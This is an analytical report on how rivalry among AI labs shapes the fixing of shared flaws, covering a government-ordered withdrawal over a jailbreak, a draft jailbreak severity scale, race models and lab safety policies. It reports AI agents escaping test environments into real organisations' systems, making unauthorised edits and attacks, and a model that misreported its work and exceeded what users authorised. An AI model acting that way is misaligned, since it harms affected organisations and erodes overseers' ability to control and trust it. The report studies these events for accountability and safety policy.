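In both versions, the two sides talked before the order and Anthropic did not withdraw the model by choice. The versions differ on how much Anthropic knew. Anthropic said in a statement that evening that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, and ITPro reports that Amazon had shared its findings with Anthropic before the order. So Anthropic probably knew enough to start on a fix, even if the government had told it little. But it had also decided that the finding was minor and common to other models, and a lab that believes this will see no reason to treat a fix as urgent. It is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone offered Anthropic a realistic amount of time to train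 a new classifier.

Anthropic told the government several times before the launch that Fable 5 was coming, and a source close to the company said officials hadn't objected. The company could reasonably have thought the model was cleared. That belief lowers a lab's estimate of *g*, and here the estimate proved badly wrong within three days.

### Amazon as investor, supplier and rival

Amazon, which reported the flaw, had several stakes in the outcome. According to aicentral's newsletter *Investor and Informant*, Amazon is Anthropic's largest financial backer, with more than $8 billion invested, and its main supplier of computing under a $100 billion commitment. Amazon also sells competing models through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and the order affected none of them.

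Anthropic gave evidence that several models could do the same thing, which suggests Amazon could have named other companies' models as well. A tester who reports on only one product concentrates the blame on its maker, even if the flaw is general, and a rival has a motive to do this. But Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and sells it computing, so it also stood to lose a great deal if Anthropic was harmed. A few weeks of extra sales on Bedrock would hardly have made up for that loss.

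There are also more ordinary explanations. Amazon told reporters that governments often ask its advice on security risks, and Nolan notes that it is unclear whether the White House had requested the test. ITPro reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised concerns about advanced models generally. Amazon's motives are uncertain, but what mattered for Anthropic was that a competitor able to find the flaw could also contact senior officials directly.

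Other rivals did gain. aicentral reports that within a day of the order, the Chinese lab Zhipu announced a new model that anyone may download, and presented the ban as proof that foreign customers can't rely on American models. Its shares closed 33% higher the following Monday. Moonshot released a coding version of Kimi K2.7 on the same day. According to Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 has the same flaw, so a customer who moved to it would have avoided only the government's response. The labs that gained had done nothing about the shared flaw, and the order didn't reach them.

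### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic fixed the flaw, which it had called minor, by working with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly blocks more coding requests. It also says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

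Moussouris told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that no one could stop this behaviour without making models worse at the legitimate work of finding bugs. Fable 5's safeguards had already hurt its benchmark results before the order. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that it fell back on an older model 100% of the time on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

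When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could identify the same weaknesses, so a blocked user may get much the same help from the older model. If so, the fix did little to limit attackers, who could also use GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and it deprived honest programmers of some of the better model's help.

In the market-share example, the first lab to fix a shared flaw wins customers. Anthropic couldn't expect this, because few customers minded the flaw and many would notice the fix. Its reasons for acting were political, since it couldn't sell the model until the government lifted the order. Bove adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have blocked the offering. Rivals whose models had the same flaw faced no order in June, and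 the official's reasoning gave them no cause to change anything.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to let them test the safeguards it adds in response. These commitments should reduce the chance of another surprise order. They also let officials learn more about Anthropic's flaws than about those of a lab that has made no such promises.

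### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about what makes a jailbreak serious, and the industry had no common way to say. Anthropic published a draft of one soon after the model's return, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A finding gets a level from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

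- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- *Breadth* is how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on a single software weakness scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
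- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

The sum gives a provisional level, which graders may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if no fix is possible in the near term or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous.

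If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a weakness in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it that month would have scored high, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even if the model behaved identically, because every security scanner now detects the weakness.

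By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did, so the finding would probably have been CJS-0.

### For and against counting only added harm

There is a good case for judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere. If a free scanner gives an attacker the same help, a fix prevents no attacks and takes engineers away from flaws that matter. A stricter classifier may also do harm by turning away defenders. Anthropic already designs its safeguards on this principle. It intends Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for weaknesses that other widely available models can't find, and it regards finding the rest as mostly useful to defenders.

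The objection to scoring a flaw against what rival models offer is that every lab can wait for the others to fix it. Suppose one jailbreak works on four labs' models and gets expert help from each that no ordinary tool provides. Each lab records a capability gain of zero because the other three models give the same help. All four rate the flaw CJS-0 and leave it in place, yet if all four fixed it, the help would no longer be available.

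When four labs' models share a flaw, how much a single fix achieves depends on how persistent attackers are. If each attacker tries one model at random and gives up when it refuses, the first lab to fix the flaw prevents a quarter of the attacks. If attackers go from model to model until one complies, the first three fixes prevent nothing and the last prevents everything. Serious attackers are more likely to keep looking. Each lab would then be right that fixing its own model alone makes no difference, but if all four labs act on that reasoning, a serious flaw stays open.

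The objection is weaker for the Amazon finding than for this example. Anthropic said that the other models found the same weaknesses without a bypass, so their makers had chosen to allow the behaviour, or at least had not blocked it. In the example, each model gives the help only when someone breaks its safeguards. The draft compares a jailbreak with scanners, public hacking software and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could arguably include a rival's model with broken safeguards. A clearer rule would exclude such models. If one technique broke the safeguards of four models, graders would then treat them as four cases of a single flaw, and score the flaw against what attackers could do if every lab had fixed it.

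Even that rule would have limits, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it, and no lab or government can recall it. Once a downloadable model freely gives the dangerous help, that help stays available, and strict safeguards on other models mostly inconvenience their customers.

The baseline also rises when a rival releases a more capable model with weak safeguards. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in the morning may then score nothing by the evening, and every other lab's obligation shrinks with it. If a government adopted the scale as its test for stepping in, the dilution of blame would reduce *g* as well as *m*. Anthropic instead wants the scale to give governments an agreed standard for when to act, so that a minor finding doesn't take a model off the market again. The scale could serve both purposes if graders had to report a shared flaw to every lab that has it,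 with one deadline for all of them to act.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

Some flaws are shared because the labs use the same supplier. Over the summer of 2026, four labs admitted that their agents had entered real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Much of this traced back to one firm, Irregular, which runs such tests for several labs and had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Irregular confirmed to Bloomberg that break-ins by all four labs' models were part of the same problem (*Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Bloomberg story in The Business Times). In OpenAI's most serious case, which was separate, its models got out of the company's own test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

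The disclosures came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | What became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | A break-in at Hugging Face by unknown AI agents | The victim detected and reported it |
| 21 July | OpenAI's responsibility for that break-in | OpenAI's admission, after the victim's report |
| 30 July | Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | Anthropic searched its own records |
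| 4 August | Unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in British government tests | The tester reported them |
| 5 August | A further OpenAI break-in, in an Irregular test | OpenAI's own post |
| 5 August | A break-in by a Meta model, in an Irregular test | Meta confirmed a news report |
| September | A fourth Anthropic break-in, from January | Anthropic found more records while preparing for outside reviewers |
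| September | OpenAI agents' activity on public wikis and an attack on RubyGems, a software library service | Outside researchers |
| 18 September | Three break-ins by Google's Gemini in May | Google confirmed them after press inquiries |

Willison (2026), a programmer who kept a running record of the cases, supplies much of this sequence.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July because of OpenAI's admission two days earlier. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, examined 141,006 test runs, and had found the three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July and urged other labs to search their own records.

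Meta and Google may then have learned of their cases from the supplier, Irregular, whereas Anthropic had searched for its own. Irregular says it notified the labs in late July, and according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of its cases at the end of the month. Anthropic had alerted Irregular on 27 July, so its search probably helped to uncover the others' cases, though neither company has described it that way.

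80,000 Hours points to a May 2026 assessment in which METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, listed 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions at leading labs. This general warning was already available, but Anthropic began searching its test records only after OpenAI admitted a specific break-in with a named victim. Even after OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute began a test four days later, on 25 July, in which it deliberately gave models internet access. It later counted 19 occasions on which agents took unauthorised action online. OpenAI says that two of these involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models.

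A search done under time pressure can also overlook evidence. Anthropic said in September that its July search had missed a set of records that turned out to involve internet access. It found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they included the record of the January break-in.

### Admitting a flaw that others share

Once several labs had admitted the flaw, the next admission should have done little harm to the lab making it. Meta took advantage of this by telling Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Anthropic instead stressed the differences. It praised OpenAI for publishing, but pointed out that it had found its own cases, while OpenAI's had come to light through the victim; that its models had used an open connection, while OpenAI's had broken out; and that its newest model had stopped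 on recognising a real target. It judged the cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as both, and named recklessness and motivated reasoning as faults in the models.

Google said nothing in public about the break-ins for about seven weeks. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that it disclosed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the model had done no damage and had stopped when it realised its mistake, much as a hunter of software bugs would. It had told the three companies and the federal authorities, who were the most directly concerned. But *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google was by then one of the only labs with no security lapse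 on the public record.

In the market-share example, such silence could raise a lab's share from 25% to 40%. If buyers believe that three of four labs have a flaw and the fourth doesn't, the fourth holds 40% of the market, the same share it would hold if it had fixed the flaw first. It falls back to 25% when it admits to having the flaw. A lab can therefore gain as much by hiding a flaw as by fixing it, for as long as buyers can't tell the difference. The sums at stake here were surely much smaller, since the break-ins did not harm the labs' customers, and there is no evidence that Google reasoned this way. But dilution limits the damage of admitting a flaw only when people already know that the flaw is shared, and a lab they believe to be free of it has the most to lose by admitting it.

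Outsiders uncovered most of the cases that the labs hadn't looked for. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only a week after it happened, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. Outside researchers found the wiki activity and the RubyGems attack. 80,000 Hours concludes that the public shouldn't depend on labs to volunteer such incidents. The main evidence on the other side is Anthropic's search, which the lab undertook on its own initiative, but only after a rival's embarrassment prompted it.

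### Repairing a shared supplier

Fixing the Irregular cases differed from fixing a model because the faulty environment belonged to one firm. When Irregular corrected it, the problem ended for all four labs. No lab could win customers by fixing it first or gain by waiting for the others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Irregular was also drafting new standards for testing AI models safely.

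Each lab still had to deal with its own monitoring and its models' behaviour. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own tests. It built a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to leave the test environment, the classifier blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI listed closer monitoring of its models' reasoning, faster work on alignment and a centralised process for handling incidents. It also told JFrog, which makes the software that had separated the test from the internet, about the flaws its models had exploited. According to Willison, JFrog's next release credited OpenAI staff with finding eight security flaws. That patch protects every company that uses the software, including OpenAI's competitors. Meta promised a full account after its investigation.

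Much of what came out in the autumn had happened before these remedies, so it did not mean they had failed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its systems and reported in October that OpenAI agents had been active there. Willison dates the agents' first edits to May.

Anthropic's rules for outside testers may have the widest effect. Any organisation that tests unreleased Claude models with reduced safeguards must now cut off internet access by default, check the isolation before every test, state in each prompt what the model may not touch, and monitor the test as it runs. The rules formally cover only tests of Claude, but a testing firm that works for several labs is unlikely to take these precautions for only one of them, so Anthropic's competitors will probably get some of the protection too.

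## Pressure to release before rivals

Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable 5 while the model was off the market, so it had a strong incentive to finish the fix first. Labs usually have to fix flaws while their products are on sale and rivals are releasing new ones.

The argument that rivalry discourages fixes depends on *d*, the cost of delay in the decision rule. Repairing a flaw often takes the same engineers and computers as building the next model, so a lab that fears a late launch has a reason to postpone the repair until after the launch.

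The size of *d* depends partly on the fix. Adding a phrase to a list of blocked requests delays nothing, but retraining a model takes computers away from work on its successor. Some safeguards also use computers for as long as they run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for a new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors.

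How much a lab loses by stopping to repair a flaw also depends on whether its rivals stop. If a shared flaw forces four labs to spend two weeks on the same repair, all four release two weeks later and none falls behind. If only one lab stops, it falls two weeks behind the others.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) gave the argument an early mathematical form. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The team with the highest *c − s* wins.

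The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a losing team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here *e* measures enmity, from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* (epsilon) raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s × e*, because the winner expects *s* and a loser expects *s(1 − e)*. The cut also has a cost, since the team runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

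*s × e / μ = 1/n*, so *s = μ / (e × n)*

If this exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions. Safety falls as more teams join because each is less likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong. Jo's browser makers also did less as rivals joined, but because each had a smaller share of the users.

If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, so winning would be worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s(1 − e)*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while a leader that is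 1 ahead can take every precaution.

The third case falls between these two. Each team knows only its own capability, and the weakest teams take the most risk. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

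Halving the enmity between teams lowers the figures for five teams to 20%, 44% and 45%. But more teams don't always increase the danger. When capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely wins in a larger field. With the importance of capability at *μ* = 5 and enmity at *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

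The result on knowledge is about capability, so it doesn't count against publishing safety comparisons. But it suggests that ranking models by ability could add to the pressure to release first, because a ranking shows a lab how close its rivals are.

These numbers are weak evidence of how a lab will respond to a published jailbreak, because the model assumes a single race with one prize, in which each team sets its safety level once. A real lab can release an AI system with a flaw and repair it a week later, and a lab that comes second still has customers. Most of the danger in the model comes from the assumption that coming second is nearly worthless. The leader's choice of safety level is the part that applies best to fixes, because a lab with a rival just behind it has the least time to spare for repairs.

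### Two players and a choice of speed

Few researchers have watched people make this kind of choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the decisions of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

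The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

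Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their two main predictions, and the results supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The prize may explain the first result. In a nine-round race against somebody who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once would win all 100 points, with only a 10% chance of a setback even under the harshest rule.

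The other findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest is that players copied each other. A rival's Unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after a rival chose Safe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this estimate was barely statistically significant, and in another version of the analysis it was not. By the same estimates, a lead slightly raised the odds that a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival would choose Unsafe again.

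Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether players would have acted more safely without one. Setbacks in the game hit only the player who took the risk, whereas a jailbreak mostly harms people outside the lab. Players also never had to decide whether to fix a product already on sale. Still, if labs behave like the players, they will respond to what other labs do, and one lab's visible restraint could encourage others to hold back.

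### Safety policies that refer to competitors

Two leading labs have written this kind of response into their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards each requires. An ability counts as High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and as Critical if it opens a new one. Under a clause added in April 2025, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of ability.

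Before OpenAI changes its safeguards in response to a careless rival, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim. OpenAI argues that a careless rival raises the danger to the world and so limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is sound if attackers try one model after another until one complies.

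The clause limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, because they must stay stronger than the careless rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and the least careful developer's rate 3, OpenAI could come down to about 4. Two labs with the same clause couldn't keep undercutting each other as the teams in the race model can, but one careless release of a capable model would lower the minimum for both.

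Fortune (2025) reported that critics picked out this clause as soon as it appeared. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached a broader conclusion, stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The framework's text gives some support for this conclusion. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

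The competitor clause is mainly about new releases, but it could also affect known flaws. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, the framework commits it to check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are still sufficient. The framework sets no deadline and doesn't promise to withdraw the model. The panel also considers other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. If it reviews a jailbroken safeguard in the same way, a rival's weak product could make the repair look unnecessary, even if no one invokes the clause.

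Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models could be. Anthropic used to promise a pause if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, from February 2026, makes some of the commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it leads the race and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant. This resembles the race model, in which only a team with a comfortable lead takes full precautions. The commitment covers the development of more powerful models, so a lab could meet it in full without fixing an ordinary jailbreak.

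Felstead quotes an older promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A lab that meant to keep the promise would have little enmity, in the race model's sense, and so less reason to cut corners. But the promise applies only near the end of the race, and only if OpenAI accepts that the other project is careful.

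### Staff warnings at OpenAI

The clearest account of a release schedule taking priority over a known weakness is a New York Times investigation, reprinted in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed senior executives with concerns that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests or keeping them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

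OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. He conceded "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the messages, and Pusateri didn't deny the exchange in his published reply.

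In the decision rule, the executives set *d* high and *g*, the expected cost from governments and courts, low. The weakness was still private, so no customer could have left over it, and *m* was close to zero. After the break-in, the same weakness led to months of scrutiny of OpenAI. The executives may have underestimated the risk because they were weighing a certain delay against an accident that had not yet happened.

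No rival is mentioned in the messages quoted in the story, and a company without competitors would also have launch dates. Outsiders made the link to competition, including Joshua Saxe of the firm Abundant Security, who said OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, saw the trouble as partly specific to OpenAI, though he thought other labs were not much better. If he is right, competition can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and Google faced it too.

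The same investigation describes two flaws that outside researchers reported to OpenAI, and release pressure does not seem to have delayed the repair of either. In July, the security firm Hacktron used an Anthropic model to find a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called the researchers' methods "pretty sad", then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation found a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The report stalled until the researcher Patrick Wardle contacted friends at the company and Stuckey, who responded. OpenAI then fixed the bug and paid $500. A company that pays little for reports and answers them slowly could leave flaws open even without rivals.

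### Stopping while rivals continued

From August, OpenAI took several steps that one would not expect from a lab under pressure to release before its rivals. On the 18th it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for the latest models it intended to release. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company attributed these decisions to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have Critical hacking ability. It said its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

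OpenAI's competitors were not stopping. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A PYMNTS headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, describes Meta as speeding up.

Government pressure may help explain why OpenAI stopped anyway. According to TechSpot, the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so another break-in would have been expensive. The threat and the planned sale would both raise *g*, which the executives had apparently set too low a few months before.

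OpenAI's pause in September is a better example of stopping to fix a known flaw. On September 20, a model in training used a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to get past the company's network barriers and reach the internet. OpenAI says it then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a control that can, within 35 seconds, stop research models from producing further output. However, the flaw was in its research systems, so customers kept the products they had.

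A week later, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better at complex tasks and less likely to leave them unfinished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it was less truthful than GPT-6 Astra in telling users what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond what they had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a "trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

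Pulling Astra 6.1 probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have at most other times. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, as thezvi points out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell. GPT-6.2 followed in November, and insiders blamed OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn mainly on that model's weak reception, not on the gap before its release.

The problems with GPT-6.1 would also have harmed OpenAI's own customers, since an agent that misreports its work is a worse product. Chief executive Sam Altman described the decision to hold it back as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. A lab might hold back such a model for purely commercial reasons and still launch one whose main weakness was a jailbreak that endangers people other than its customers.

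In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the caution as lasting policy. Every model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. "These requirements slow the pace of model releases," the company wrote. The policy covers new models, so a flaw found in a model already on sale would fall under it only if OpenAI reopened the review.

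### Proposals to slow every lab

A lab that doesn't want to slow down alone has a reason to want its rivals slowed too. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had safeguards approved by an outside party. According to thezvi, OpenAI replied that it would work with states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This reply could be an attempt to deflect the lawsuit, but a rule that binds every lab also removes most of the competitive disadvantage of obeying it.

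Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. In a policy paper from around the same time, OpenAI promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It also said it would press for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a body for safety standards by early 2027.

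Antitrust law makes a firmer agreement difficult. Competitors who agree to hold back products are restricting output, one of the concerns Felstead examines. He considers a joint pause useful when models cross a danger threshold, and he recommends official guidance and legal protection for such agreements.

Labs would avoid the problem if they held back without an agreement. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the stronger top model, should quietly hold back its next one until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Players in the experiment often responded to a Safe move with similar restraint. Both labs had released new top models by the end of November, so any mutual restraint was brief.

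On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a more formal arrangement. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise them over time. To pass a limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better.

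Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he thought the measure missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to game. He also warned that the measure would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. If so, a limit meant to slow the race would encourage the kind of training that OpenAI had paused in August.

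If the labs publish how far ahead each of them is and then fail to agree on limits, they may race harder than before. In the race model, teams that know one another's capabilities generally take more risks unless they have agreed to hold back.

The proposal concerns models that don't exist yet and wouldn't oblige anyone to repair a jailbreak in a current product, but it could still affect repairs. A lab waiting at a limit has no launch to delay, so it gives up little by moving engineers to a fix, and *d* shrinks. The requirement to show adequate safeguards might matter more. If an open jailbreak in a lab's current model counted as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, the lab would have to fix the flaw before it could release the next model. Its hurry to release would then give it a reason to make the repair quickly, but also to make the repair look better than it was, unless somebody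 outside the lab tested it.

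## Whether AI labs meet the conditions that sped up software patches

Software vendors patched a shared flaw about 52 days sooner, in the early estimate, when a direct rival had it too. That pressure relied on conditions that are common in software. The vendor accepted that the flaw was its own to repair, its patch closed the hole, and customers could look up the patch's release date. The patch also gave attackers a clue to the same hole in other products, and a few sizeable companies were competing for the same customers. An AI lab has less reason to hurry wherever one of these conditions fails.

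### Which flaws AI companies accept as theirs

Many companies publish a policy on which flaw reports they will consider, and some run bug bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such policies at 264 AI companies. They took the companies from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner, so the sample includes both makers of large models and sellers of data science tools.

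The researchers found that 96 companies, or 36%, had no reporting channel, and only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. They divided the AI-related text in those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by subject. Two researchers coded the same 100 passages separately and agreed closely. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some common kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
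|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that hurt them or their customers, such as model extraction, which takes the company's property, and prompt injection, which harms the person using the product. Jailbreaks usually harm third parties, and eight of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them.

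Google's explanation was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing every jailbreak may be impossible. The first point is true of the chat itself, but somebody could use code written in that chat to attack a hospital. OpenAI argued that model safety issues are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and sent such reports to a separate channel that paid nothing. Anthropic instead expanded its bounty programme to cover jailbreaks of its safeguards.

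The counts are small, and a policy that doesn't mention a flaw may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy did not mention AI flaws. Piao and colleagues couldn't see private bounty programmes or the companies' own testing, and their data end in August 2025. Their study is therefore better evidence of which flaws companies promise to handle than of which ones they fix.

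A finder whose report falls outside these promises may struggle to get an answer. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a jailbreak that its discoverers reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They emailed Anthropic in April and May 2026 and got no meaningful feedback. They found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic, although the company takes reports through the bounty platform HackerOne. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the report on. The discoverers reported the jailbreak to Google twice through a feature inside Gemini. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about the reporting channels at Anthropic and OpenAI.

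### Security reports to OpenAI

Labs also run ordinary software around their models, such as apps, websites and sign-in systems. Three outside groups reported flaws in OpenAI's software between July and October 2026.

| Finder | Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron | A route from OpenAI's help forum into staff accounts and internal code | 25 July | Same day | $6,500 |
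| Objective-See Foundation | Malware on a Mac could take control of the ChatGPT app | September | By 25 September | $500 |
| Parameter | A shared link could take over the account of whoever opened it | 18 October | 26 October | $5,000 |

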